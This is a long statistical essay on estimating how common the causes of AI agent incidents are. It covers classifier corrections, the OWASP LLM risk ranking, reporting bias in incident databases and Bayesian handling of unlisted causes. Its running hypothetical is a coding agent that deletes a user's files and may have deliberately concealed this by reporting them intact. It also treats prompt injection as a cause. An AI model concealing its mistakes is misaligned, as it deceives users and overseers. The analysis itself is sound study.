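*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also becomes unstable when the classifier is poor, because the formula's divisor is then small. If recall and specificity are both 60%, the divisor is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of five points in the result. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that checked agents' conversations for defects had a recall of about 20%. If such a model flagged one case in ten, the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on its exact recall and specificity. The paper offers this range only as a rough illustration.

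### The OWASP incident analysis

In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) applied corrections of this kind to thousands of AI security incidents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks the ten most important risks in software that uses language models. The ranking came from practitioners' votes, which Lambros and Wilson compared with the recorded incidents. They help lead the group that produces the list, but they present the analysis as their own exploratory work, which has not been peer reviewed and doesn't represent OWASP's position.

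Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records and obtained usable labels for 6,639. Of these, 6,297 came from three databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC, a database of harms and controversies involving AI. Three language models independently assigned each record to one of 20 risk categories or marked it "out of scope". Lambros and Wilson then used hand-checked records to estimate precision and recall for each category.

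Precision was 93% for prompt injection, the term for the hostile text in the missing-files example. It was only 13% for weaknesses in vector stores, which hold text in numerical form so that a model can search it. About seven of every eight records with that label belonged elsewhere, and the models often confused this category with poisoned training data. Precision was 31% for the exposure of hidden instructions. Attackers often expose these instructions to write a better prompt injection, so a single incident can fit both categories.

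One person labelled the 1,200 records used as the main answer key. The reviewer's first judgments, made without seeing the models' votes, differed from the models' consensus in 75% of cases, but after seeing the votes, the reviewer overruled the consensus in only 46%. The models' votes therefore probably influenced the answer key that was supposed to test them.

The measured precision may not carry over to other collections either. Lambros and Wilson also classified 46 agent incidents that another OWASP group had gathered and labelled, and only 26% of the labels matched. This result is better read as a reason not to use these figures for agent incidents than as modest corroboration, which is how Lambros and Wilson read it.

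#### Whether the correction raises or lowers a count

Lambros and Wilson describe the effect of low precision in two ways. In one passage, they say that categories with low precision receive "large upward corrections" because much of their count is noise. In a later passage, they describe a moderate downward correction for categories with precision above 50% and a larger correction for the rest, without stating its direction. They give no equation that would resolve the ambiguity.

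Correcting for low precision always lowers a count. If 100 records carry a label with a precision of 13%, only 13 of them are genuine. Correcting for low recall raises the count again, so with a recall of 50%, those 13 records would imply 26 true cases. The corrected count would exceed 100 only if recall were below 13%. The first passage is therefore wrong about precision, although the total correction may still be upward where recall is very low.

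Very low recall has a large effect on estimates from the 342 records of AI harms. Lambros and Wilson had no precision checks for these records and assumed a value that averages 50%. They also had no direct measurement of recall for 16 of the 20 categories, and assumed about 1%. At those averages, the simple formula would count each labelled record as about 50 incidents. Misinformation ranks second by incidents but thirteenth by the experts' votes. Its incident estimate relies heavily on the AI-harm records, so its high rank may owe more to assumptions than to data.

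#### A category the classifier never uses

The three models' votes put 2,394 records, 36% of the total, out of scope. These records describe real harms from AI, such as biased hiring tools and mistaken facial recognition, but not weaknesses in a language model. The paper also describes a classifier that never labels a record "out of scope", even though about 38% of the hand-labelled records belong in that category.

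These are almost certainly two different classifiers. The second is the baseline, or "floor", against which Lambros and Wilson tested newer models, and they report its results separately from those of the combined vote. But their glossary describes "our" classifier only as the three-model vote. It is unclear which of the two produced the counts behind the incident ranking.

No correction can recover the missing category's base rate from the baseline's output. The baseline never uses that label, so the label's observed count and recall are zero and its specificity is 100%. Both the count formula and the Rogan-Gladen formula then require dividing zero by zero. The output would be the same whether 5% or 50% of the records were out of scope. *Catching One in Five* reports the same failure in one test, where the checking model flagged nothing. To estimate the rate, people or a classifier that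 uses the label must read a sample of the records.

Out-of-scope records inflate the named categories because they have to be assigned to one of them. Hand-checking can reveal this as low precision, and a correction can then remove the excess. Lambros and Wilson found that these errors changed the order of the categories little. The baseline's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from the hand-labelled records, where 1 means an identical order. This may be enough for a list of priorities, but Bayes' rule needs the shares themselves. Two collections can rank causes identically even if the top cause accounts for 30% of cases in one and 70% in the other.

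### Which events reach the records

Even if every label were correct, an incident database would cover only the events that someone recorded. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the filters an event must pass through: the harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it must survive, someone must report it, a database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's scope. Dramatic, new and obviously AI-related harms to vocal English-speaking consumers are among the most likely to get through.

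The effects of the filters multiply, and they can work in opposite directions. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases of missing files, 100 involve concealment. Users notice 80% of the ordinary losses but only 20% of the concealed ones, because some of the lies succeed. Of the cases users notice, 1% of the ordinary ones become public, compared with 20% of the concealed ones, because a lying agent makes a better story. The public record then contains about 79 ordinary cases and 4 concealed ones, so concealment makes up about 5% of the record but only 1% of all cases.

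In the odds form, the distortion is a single factor:

recorded odds = true odds × (chance of being recorded with this cause ÷ chance of being recorded with another cause)

Here the two chances are 4% and 0.8%, so the odds of concealment in the record are five times the true odds. Under-reporting distorts a base rate only when it differs between causes. If every case had the same chance of entering the record, however small, the counts would be too low but the shares would be right. Under-reporting usually does differ between causes, and nobody has measured these chances for AI incidents.

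Some of the differences come from publicity. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which links 1,901 incidents to companies' financial filings, notes that databases built on media coverage give too much weight to large, English-speaking AI companies. If those companies' products tend to fail in particular ways, the recorded mix of causes will be skewed towards those failures.

Other differences come from what a database was built to count. Prompt injection ranks first in the OWASP experts' vote but twelfth by incidents. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies defend against it actively, so fewer successful attacks reach the public. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026), written by one of them, offers another explanation. A vulnerability database records a specific flaw in a specific version of a product, but in a prompt injection the model does what its makers built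 it to do with text it should not have trusted, so there may be no faulty version to name. The low count is a fair sign that successful attacks are rare if the first explanation is right, but poor evidence of how common they are if the second is. In that case, using the count as the base rate for hostile text in the missing-files case would set that rate too low.

#### Disclosure in the Agent Incident Registry

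This kind of distortion is unusually easy to see in the Agent Incident Registry, because Kumar and colleagues recorded how each event became public. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. Each record needed a retrievable source and a supporting quotation. Their employer, Anaconda, sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge that this conflict of interest could affect what they collected and how they labelled it.

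| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| An agent failed without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Someone disclosed a vulnerability to be fixed | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 89% of the records in the first two rows and in under 2% of those in the last two. The overall share of 38% therefore depends mainly on how many records of each kind the collection contains. If security researchers had published twice as many demonstrations, the share would have fallen even if users had experienced the same harm. In the main population, leaving out one security researcher's website raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

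The same problem can create a false pattern. In the main population, real harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants with little independence and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This gap isn't evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because 76 of the 83 assistant records were vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure routes, and got 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. Some of the groups behind these recalculated shares contain only one or two records, so the figures don't prove that autonomy is harmless.

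According to Kumar and colleagues, NASA gives a similar warning about its long-established Aviation Safety Reporting System, stating that the voluntary reports it collects cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of events or to establish a stable trend. If this is true of aviation, which has decades of practice in collecting reports, it is certainly true of screenshots on social media.

#### Bounds and better denominators

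A classifier who knows nothing about the unrecorded cases can still calculate limits. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a method from the economist Charles Manski, in which one works out the most extreme results that the missing data would allow. For a simple share, if a fraction u of all incidents is missing from the records:

lowest true share = (1 − u) × recorded share

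highest true share = (1 − u) × recorded share + u

If 1% of recorded incidents are concealments and half of all incidents are missing from the records, the true share of concealments lies between 0.5% and 50.5%. The upper limit assumes that every missing incident was a concealment, which is hardly credible, but the records alone are not enough to rule it out. Narrowing the range requires outside information about the missing incidents.

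The best source of that knowledge is the companies that run the systems. The same paper recommends working with them to obtain internal audit data, including logs of failures caught before they did any damage. The coding agent's developer could draw a random sample of sessions in which files disappeared, whether or not anyone complained, and have engineers find the cause of each one. A few hundred such sessions would give a better base rate for common causes than thousands of public reports. For rare causes, the developer would need to draw a larger sample, or oversample suspicious sessions and then weight them to match their true frequency.

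*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI with systemic risk to report serious incidents. A draft of the accompanying code of practice also called for an analysis of root causes. This reporting should improve the evidence about serious incidents, but the loss of one user's project folder would probably not count as serious.

### Labels that people dispute

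Even when an incident is recorded, its label may be open to argument. Kumar and colleagues marked 113 of their 487 records as debatable because readers could reasonably disagree about the AI's role, such as whether an agent had acted or a person had acted on its output. They had counted 65 of these debatable records among the 380 in which an agent acted, and the other 48 among the rest.

They handled the disagreement by calculating the lowest and highest possible shares of real harm among agent-acted records. For the lowest, they counted every disputed record without harm as agent-acted and excluded every disputed record with harm. For the highest, they did the reverse. The limits were 27% and 42%, compared with 33% under the original labels. These figures apply to the 380 agent-acted records, not to the main population, whose share was 24%.

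Dropping the disputed records gives 32%, which is close to 33%, but how those records are labelled could move the result by 15 percentage points. Collecting more records would not narrow this range if the new ones were just as ambiguous. The range also depends on the other 374 labels being correct, and it is too narrow if some of them are wrong.

For the missing files, suppose engineers review 3,000 past cases and find 30 clear concealments and 120 cases they cannot agree on. The base rate of concealment is then between 1% and 5%, which puts the posterior probability for the user's case between about 8% and 32%. A classifier can report that range without resolving any of the 120 disputed cases. If even 32% is too low to justify an accusation, resolving them would not change that decision.

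### When a new model changes the mix

Base rates also go out of date. If a new version of the coding agent makes fewer mistakes with file paths, every other cause will account for a larger share of the missing-file cases, even if none has become more common. In the example, halving the number of ordinary errors and changing nothing else would raise the base rate of concealment from 1% to about 1.5%.

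Public records are a poor guide to such changes because reporting habits change at the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an index of AI incidents for insurers, finds that two effects pull the AI Incident Database in opposite directions. Public attention to AI produces more reports, so incidents seem to rise with use, but familiarity makes individual failures less newsworthy. The number of reports could therefore stay steady even if the number of incidents rose or fell sharply.

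A developer with a steady stream of reports can improve its base-rate estimates by correcting for label shift. This method assumes that the mix of causes has changed but that the reports from each cause look the same as before. If so, a classifier's recall and specificity on old reports still hold for new ones, and the developer can use them to calculate the new mix without labelling new cases.

With two categories, this is the Rogan-Gladen formula. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses it under the name "adjusted count". Suppose that concealment caused 1% of cases with the old agent, and that the program for finding it has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The program would have flagged about 1.9% of the old reports. If it flags 4.6% after the new agent's release, the estimated share of cases caused by concealment is (0.046 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90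 + 0.99 − 1), or about 4%. With that base rate and unchanged likelihoods, the posterior probability of concealment in the user's case would rise from 8% to about 27%.

With more causes, there is one equation for each label:

share of reports with label i = sum over all causes j of (chance that cause j receives label i × share of cause j)

The developer uses old, hand-labelled cases to estimate how likely the classifier is to give each label to each cause, then counts the labels on the new reports and solves for each cause's share. The equations have a unique solution only if the causes produce different patterns of labels. If the classifier treats ordinary error and wrong permissions identically, the developer can estimate their combined share but not the share of each.

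The estimate assumes that each cause still produces the same kind of report, and a new model can easily break that assumption. If the new agent writes more confident and detailed replies, its ordinary errors may look more like deception. The program would also flag 4.6% of reports if concealment had stayed at 1% while the program's specificity fell from 99% to about 96%, so we can't tell from the flagged share alone whether concealment rose fourfold or the program became slightly less reliable.

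*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* states that when a language model grades other models, one set of measurements of the grader's accuracy can validly be reused for several models only if the grader behaves the same way towards all of them. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) likewise requires the hand-labelled cases to represent the new ones. Even when it judged a comparison suitable for correction, the remaining uncertainty was too large to show which of two conditions had the higher rate.

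The developer can test the assumption by hand-labelling a small random sample of the new reports, both flagged and unflagged. If 100 newly flagged reports contain about 78 genuine concealments, the fourfold rise is probably real. If they contain about 20, the program has become less specific.

The sample also protects against a failure that the equations cannot detect. The equations contain unknown shares only for the causes on the list. If the new agent loses files in a way that no earlier agent did, the classifier will still give reports of those losses familiar labels, and solving the equations will divide the reports among the familiar causes.

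## Reasoning about a cause nobody has listed

The catch-all hypothesis for the missing files is that none of the four named causes is the true one. The earlier calculation listed it as "something else", with a base rate of 0.04 and a placeholder likelihood of 0.10. The likelihood is harder to estimate than the base rate. Some unlisted causes would nearly always lead to a false reply and others never would, and the likelihood is an average over all of them, weighted by how common each one is. Nobody can calculate that average without knowing what the causes are.

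A likelihood must lie between 0 and 1, so a classifier can find out how much the placeholder matters by trying the whole range.

| Likelihood of the false statement under "something else" | Something else | Ordinary error | Deliberate concealment | Odds of concealment to ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 75% | 8.6% | 0.114 |
| 0.10 | 4% | 72% | 8.2% | 0.114 |
| 0.50 | 18% | 62% | 7.1% | 0.114 |
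| 1 | 30% | 53% | 6.0% | 0.114 |

The odds in the last column never change, because the odds form of Bayes' rule leaves out every cause except the two it compares.

The upper limit on the probability of each named cause is equally secure. The probability of concealment is 8.6% if unlisted causes are impossible, and lower under any other assumption about them. Someone who has no idea how common unlisted causes are can therefore still conclude that it is below 9%, provided that the figures for the named causes are right.

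Lower limits are less certain. The probability of ordinary error stays above 50% in every row, but it would fall below 50% if the catch-all's base rate were above about 4.7%, instead of 4%, and unlisted causes always led to the false reply. The catch-all's probability is the least certain, since it could be anything from 0 to 30%. It is therefore easier to argue that the agent probably did not conceal the deletion than to establish what happened.

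### Barnard, Lindley and the missing alternatives

The statisticians George Barnard and Leonard Savage argued over this problem in a discussion published in 1962, part of which appears in the blog post *G.A. Barnard*. Barnard pointed out that the probabilities of a set of hypotheses add up to one only if the set includes every possible explanation, and thought nobody could ever list them all. He preferred to report likelihoods, which don't have to add up to one. Savage replied that one can always complete the list with "something else". He admitted that the probability of the data under "something else" would be vague, but thought the method workable if one believed "something else" was improbable. Barnard asked what probability a penny would have of landing heads under the hypothesis "something else".

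Dennis Lindley considered the objection a red herring. He took posterior probabilities to be only the probabilities of the suggested hypotheses if one of them is true. If someone proposed a brilliant new hypothesis, he would add it. Another participant, Bartlett, objected that its prior would then be zero one day and positive the next. Lindley answered that he had set aside a small probability, ε, for other hypotheses. Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1, and that the choice of a letter normally used for small numbers had "an emotional significance."

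Barnard's strongest point was that probabilities based on different lists of alternatives may not be comparable, even if they are numerically equal. Suppose three teams study the user's screenshot, and none allows for unlisted causes. A team that considers all four named causes puts concealment at 8.6%. One that considers only ordinary error and concealment gets 10%, and one that considers only wrong permissions and concealment gets 44%. All three have calculated correctly. Lindley was right that each figure has a clear meaning, but a database that stored "44%" without the list of causes it was based on would mislead its readers.

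Later philosophers looked for a way to acknowledge unlisted hypotheses without calculating with them. In 1970, Abner Shimony suggested including a catch-all as a reserve for theories that nobody had yet proposed, but advised against giving it a number. Investigators would calculate only with hypotheses that had been seriously proposed. Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that the catch-all is not a genuine hypothesis, so investigators don't need to calculate its probability.

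Comparing only named causes is enough for some decisions, such as which of two repairs to try first, but not for an accusation. Suppose the developer recovers the log described earlier, which raises the odds of concealment against ordinary error to 160 to 70. Someone who considered only those two causes would call concealment 70% probable, but that figure is correct only if nothing else could have happened. Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, makes the same point about criminal trials. Legal scholars have proposed that a conviction should require a probability of guilt of at least 0.9, 0.95 or even 0.99, but the odds between two stories give that probability only if one of them must be true.

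### When an improbable alternative matters

Savage's condition was that "something else" should be improbable. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) proved in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* that this is not always enough.

They imagine an urn that holds a million billion balls. Someone filled it according to one of 26 theories, labelled A to Z, chosen by tossing a coin until it landed heads. Theory A is true if the first toss was heads, which has a probability of about one half. Theory B is true if heads first came up on the second toss, at about one quarter, and so on down to Theory Z, at about 1.5 in 100 million. Under Theory A, every ball is marked A except one, which is marked Z. Theories B to Y follow the same pattern with their own letters. Under Theory Z, every ball is marked Z.

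A person draws one ball and it has a Z on it. Under each of Theories A to Y, the chance of this was one in a million billion, but under Theory Z it was certain. Theory Z is now almost certainly true, and the probability of Theory A has dropped from one half to about 3 in 100 million. (The paper's figure is 3 in 10 million, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the argument.) If the person had left out Theories X, Y and Z from the start because their combined probability was only about one in ten million, the calculation would still put Theory A at 50% after the draw.

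The algebra behind this is short. For any named cause:

posterior = (base rate × likelihood) ÷ (N + R)

N is the sum, over the named causes, of each cause's base rate times the likelihood of the evidence under it. R is the same product for all unlisted causes taken together. R can't exceed the base rate of the unlisted causes, so it may be very small. But dropping R is safe only if it is also small compared with N, and N is itself very small when the evidence is improbable under every named cause.

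Fitelson and Thomason conclude that one can ignore improbable theories if at least one named theory makes the evidence reasonably probable, or if none of the omitted theories does. The first condition is too weak as worded. The missing-files case meets it because concealment makes the agent's false reply 80% probable, yet the catch-all could still have a posterior probability of 30%. This is possible because concealment is so rare that it adds only 0.008 to N. It is safer to compare the catch-all's base rate, here 0.04, with N itself, here 0.093.

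Stranger evidence would make the problem much worse. Suppose the user's files all appear in the project of another customer, whom the user has never heard of. If the probability of this is 1 in 10,000 under each named cause and 1 in 100 under the catch-all, the catch-all's posterior probability is 81%, despite its base rate of 4%. But nobody knows the second figure, so the classifier should again try the whole range from 0 to 1, which gives the catch-all a posterior anywhere from 0 to 99.8%. The odds among the named causes would still be correct but of little use, because the true cause could easily be something else.

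### Adding a new cause to the list

Surprising evidence often leads people to think of new causes, but a standard Bayesian calculation has no place for them. If the named causes already share all the probability, a new one starts at zero, and no evidence can raise it because zero times any likelihood is zero. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, solve this by taking the new cause's probability from the catch-all.

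Their example is a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each one for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a kitchen that takes the required precautions and 20% in a kitchen that doesn't. All five tests are positive. This result is more than three million times as probable in a careless kitchen as in a careful one, but even in a careless kitchen its probability is only about 1 in 3,000. The inspector wonders whether her test strips were contaminated, in which case every test would have been positive regardless of the food. If she considered the three hypotheses equally probable before the tests, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

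The five positives were surprising because even a careless kitchen would usually produce none or one. But evidence can be improbable without being surprising. Any exact wording of an agent's reply is improbable under every cause, so that improbability alone is no reason to suspect a new cause.

To apply the rule, the classifier splits the catch-all's base rate between the new cause and a smaller catch-all, then estimates how probable the existing evidence would be under the new cause. The figures for the old causes do not change. In the missing-files case, suppose the developer's engineers discover from another customer's logs that one copy of the agent can empty a temporary folder just after another copy has checked the files in it. The engineers estimate that this causes 3% of missing-file cases, which leaves 1% for causes still unlisted. The copy that checked the files nearly always tells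 the user that they are intact, so the likelihood is 0.90.

| Cause | Base rate | Likelihood | Base rate × likelihood | Posterior before the discovery | Posterior after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.070 | 72.2% | 57.9% |
| Wrong permissions or instructions | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| Hostile text | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| Deliberate concealment | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 | 8.2% | 6.6% |
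| Interference between copies | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.027 | not listed | 22.3% |
| Something else | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.121 | 100% | 100% |

The probability of ordinary error has fallen by 14 percentage points, although the classifier has learned nothing new about this user's files. It fell because the placeholder of 0.10 for the likelihood of the false reply under "something else" was too low. Averaged over the new cause and the smaller catch-all, that likelihood is 0.70. A classifier who had reported a range of 53% to 75% for ordinary error, rather than 72%, would have nothing to retract. The odds of concealment against ordinary error are still 0.114.

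Wenmackers and Romeijn would not have used the figure of 0.04. Their method allows a definite probability for the catch-all, but they advise leaving it unspecified. The classifier could then calculate that ordinary error is about 2.6 times as probable as interference between copies, but not that interference has a probability of 22%. They accept this limitation and hold that people should believe the calculated probabilities only on the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those they are considering.

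The philosopher John Earman pointed out in 1992 that a definite reserve shrinks with each new cause. Once interference between copies has taken 0.03, the next new cause can start with at most 0.01, however common it really is. An unspecified reserve cannot run out like this, but Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) object in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* that it is then unclear whether the reserve limits the probability of new hypotheses at all. For incident reports, a definite reserve seems preferable, as long as the classifier re-estimates every base rate when the reserve looks too small.

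### Do the old odds always hold?

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a similar rule in 2013, which they called "reverse Bayesianism". It applies when someone comes to consider a possibility they had not thought of before, which philosophers call awareness growth. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes the rule as requiring that the ratio between the probabilities of any two events the person was already considering stay the same.

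Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson reject this as a general rule, and Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, builds further counterexamples on one of theirs. The rule can fail because a new possibility can change how well the old hypotheses explain the evidence. The log that raised the odds of concealment to 160 to 70 recorded the agent listing the folder's contents just before it replied. This seemed 20 times as probable under concealment as under ordinary error, because an honest agent would have noticed that the files were gone. Suppose someone points out that the listing command sometimes shows an old, saved copy of the folder's contents. An agent that had deleted the files by mistake could have looked, seen them listed and honestly reported them intact. If the log is then only 4 times as probable under concealment, the odds fall to 32 to 70, and ordinary error becomes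 more probable than concealment.

Defenders of the rule can reply that an out-of-date listing changes how the old causes produce the evidence but is not a new rival cause. Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule covers only new hypotheses that come out of the catch-all. The reply is fair, but it means a classifier must recheck the likelihoods of the old causes before carrying their odds forward. Romanovskiy similarly concludes that the rule has exceptions but can still form part of a general procedure for revising probabilities.

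Anna Mahtani raised a different problem, which arises when two descriptions cover the same cases until someone thinks of a new possibility. Suppose a classifier thinks an outsider could destroy the user's files only by using hostile text. "Hostile text" and "an outsider did it" then have the same probability. When a colleague suggests that someone may have stolen the user's password, "an outsider did it" covers more cases than "hostile text", so they cannot both keep their old odds against ordinary error. The rule alone doesn't determine which of them should. In incident work, that depends on which cases were counted in the base rate. If the 5% came from cases in which engineers had found hostile text, hostile text should keep its odds. If it came from cases labelled "outside attack", some of that 5% belongs to stolen passwords.

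If a standard Bayesian's list of hypotheses includes the true one from the start, their predictions are practically certain to approach the correct ones as evidence accumulates. Sterkenburg and de Heide proved that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee, even after someone adds the true hypothesis to the list. People can keep proposing false hypotheses that fit all the past data, and the method gives each one credit for evidence that its inventor had already seen. After any odd incident, for example, someone can invent a cause that would have made exactly those events certain.

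The proposed remedy gives a new hypothesis no credit for old evidence. It sets the hypothesis's likelihood for past data equal to the overall probability that the classifier had already given those data, which was 0.097 in the missing-files case. The posterior probability of interference between copies would then stay at its base rate of 3% instead of rising to 22%, and only later cases could raise it. That is too strict here, because the engineers found the failure in another customer's logs and did not invent it to explain this screenshot. It would be about right for a cause someone made up after reading the user's post.

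### Can anyone put a number on "something else"?

Many of these writers avoid giving the catch-all a definite probability because nobody knows what it contains. Chloé de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that this is a poor reason, because understanding a hypothesis is separate from knowing how probable it is. Someone who receives a wrapped book might have heard of novels and poetry collections but not of short stories. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient may have good reason to think the book is neither a novel nor a poetry collection, without being able to say what it is. Another recipient might know what novels and poems are but have no idea which the giver would prefer.

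De Canson also argues that nobody can avoid hypotheses of this kind. Anyone who considers whether it will rain must also consider whether it won't, and "no rain" covers every other possibility. On this view, adding a cause to the list divides an existing category more finely, as when someone who knows about poetry learns that poems can be in prose or verse. The orthodox method, in which every hypothesis has a definite probability, then needs no special rule for new causes.

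This argument works well for the catch-all's base rate, because a developer can count how often past investigations ended with a cause that was not on the list. It is less convincing for the likelihood. The developer could count how often the agent in those investigations falsely said that the files were intact, but those causes are now on the list, and causes still unlisted may lead to quite different replies. Romanovskiy argues that no method succeeds in giving the catch-all either a prior or a likelihood, and also denies that people must always include a catch-all. For a single incident, it is reasonable to estimate the base rate and try every likelihood from 0 to 1, as in the first table above.

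### Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford gave a reason to think the catch-all is often very probable. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he examined cases in which scientists had accepted a theory after rejecting all the rivals they could think of. Later scientists took seriously, and even preferred, theories that the earlier scientists had never thought of. Stanford inferred that today's fundamental theories probably also have equally plausible rivals that nobody has thought of. He concluded that scientists should use these theories to make predictions without believing they are true.

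Samuel Ruhmkorff works out what this would mean for probabilities in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*. Suppose an investigation rules out every named hypothesis except one, H, but finds no evidence against the catch-all. The highest probability that H can reach is then:

P(H) ÷ [P(H) + P(catch-all)]

If a hypothesis H probably has an unlisted rival that is at least as plausible, the catch-all must be at least about as probable as H. So the probability of H can't exceed about one half, however many named rivals the investigators eliminate.

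For the missing files, suppose that the three less common causes keep their combined base rate of 26%, but ordinary error and the catch-all have 37% each. If engineers rule out the three less common causes, the probability of ordinary error rises to only 50%. With the original base rates of 70% for ordinary error and 4% for the catch-all, it would rise to 95%. Stanford's premise therefore makes a large difference if it applies to incident reports.

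Elimination is a weak way to establish a rare cause even without that premise. If engineers rule out the three other named causes, and the evidence is equally probable under concealment and the catch-all, the probability of concealment is 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 20%, so an accusation based only on elimination could be wrong four times in five.

Ruhmkorff's limit also assumes that no evidence counts against the catch-all. In fundamental physics, it is hard to see what could count against a theory that nobody has stated, but incident investigators are often in a better position. Suppose the log contains a delete command with a mistyped path that leads to the user's folder. Such a log might be 90% probable under ordinary error, but a cause unrelated to mistakes in the command would rarely produce one. If the log is at most 2% probable under all unlisted causes taken together, the probability of ordinary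 error rises to about 98%, even if it and the catch-all started out equally probable.

#### When past failures are a reason for doubt

Without direct evidence of that kind, much depends on whether past failures to list the right cause show that the catch-all is as probable as the best named cause. Ruhmkorff thinks Stanford's history supports only a weaker claim, that people are bad at noticing plausible alternatives when they exist. It doesn't follow that such alternatives exist in every field. Nineteenth-century biologists failed to think of several plausible theories of heredity, but modern genetics is so different from their work that their failure may be only weak evidence that geneticists today are missing plausible theories too.

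He finds more promise in a method that John Ioannidis used for medical research. Ioannidis identified features of studies and publishing practices that contribute to false results, such as small samples and a bias towards publishing positive findings. Those features are a reason to doubt new studies that share them. The same method would suit incident investigations. Suppose the developer reopens 200 closed cases and finds 40 in which the true cause was missing from the list. If 36 of the 40 involved several agents working together, and the list was written for agents working alone, the developer has good reason to distrust the list in cases with several agents and much less reason to distrust it in other cases.

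It also matters whether the missed cases had the same cause. If interference between copies explains nearly all of the 36, adding it to the list removes most of the problem, but if they had a dozen different causes, the list is probably still missing others. Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule makes the catch-all smaller after every discovery in both situations. Ruhmkorff notes that discovering a superior new theory may instead be a reason to make the catch-all larger, because it is further evidence that people overlook good explanations.

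Broad categories can hide these failures. A scheme that sorts every incident into "the agent made a mistake" and "the agent did not make a mistake" covers every possible case, so no audit would find one outside it. But the second category is a catch-all, and nobody can say how probable a given log would be under it. Ruhmkorff gives an example from the study of human origins, where researchers once debated whether modern humans had evolved in Africa or in several regions. Genetic evidence has since led them to replace those two options with many theories about how much ancient populations interbred. The original options covered every possibility, but they were too general to test properly.

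The "cathedral problem" in Ruhmkorff's title refers to masons who start a cathedral they will not live to see finished. Scientists may likewise have thought of every plausible theory in their field, but the evidence for this may take generations to appear. He tentatively concludes that until then they may reasonably be optimistic or pessimistic about their best theories. A company that runs a coding agent seldom has to wait so long, because it can reopen a sample of closed cases and check whether its list of causes included the true ones.

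A classifier who has no such audit could reasonably use the default that Jellema proposes for courts. They may presume that their list of explanations is complete unless they have good reason to suspect that a plausible one is missing. For the user's screenshot, evidence that two copies of the agent had been running would be a good reason if the list contained only single-agent causes, but the mere possibility of an unknown cause would not.

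## How much probability to give to "other"

In the missing-files example, 4% was reserved for "something else". A classifier can choose this figure by judgment or calculate it from past cases. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people using judgment tend to give too little probability to causes outside the list. Counting past cases works better, but only under conditions that AI systems often don't meet.

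### The car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people judge a diagram of the ways a system can fail, using the reasons a car might not start. The full diagram had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The researchers asked 93 students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimate how many each branch had caused. Two other groups, of 29 and 26 students, saw diagrams with three of the named branches missing. The researchers warned all the students that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

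If branches that account for 39% of failures are removed from the diagram, "all other problems" should grow by 39 percentage points. The figures below come from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account by the same researchers, except for the last column, which is calculated. It shows what "other" would have received if people had completely forgotten the missing causes and scaled up the remaining branches to fill 100%.

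| Group and missing branches | "Other", full diagram | "Other", short diagram | Consistent answer | Answer if forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 16.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 9.7% |

The students in the first row almost entirely overlooked the missing causes. They raised the battery's share from 26% to 43%, although they had learned nothing new about batteries. In a second study, people who saw a short diagram also judged starting failures less likely overall. A classifier with a short list of causes may therefore underestimate how often an agent fails and misjudge why.

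The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, which seems harsh. The mechanics raised "other" by 41% of the required amount, compared with 16% for the students who had the same branches missing. But the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, and the probability they gave "other" was still less than half of what consistency required.

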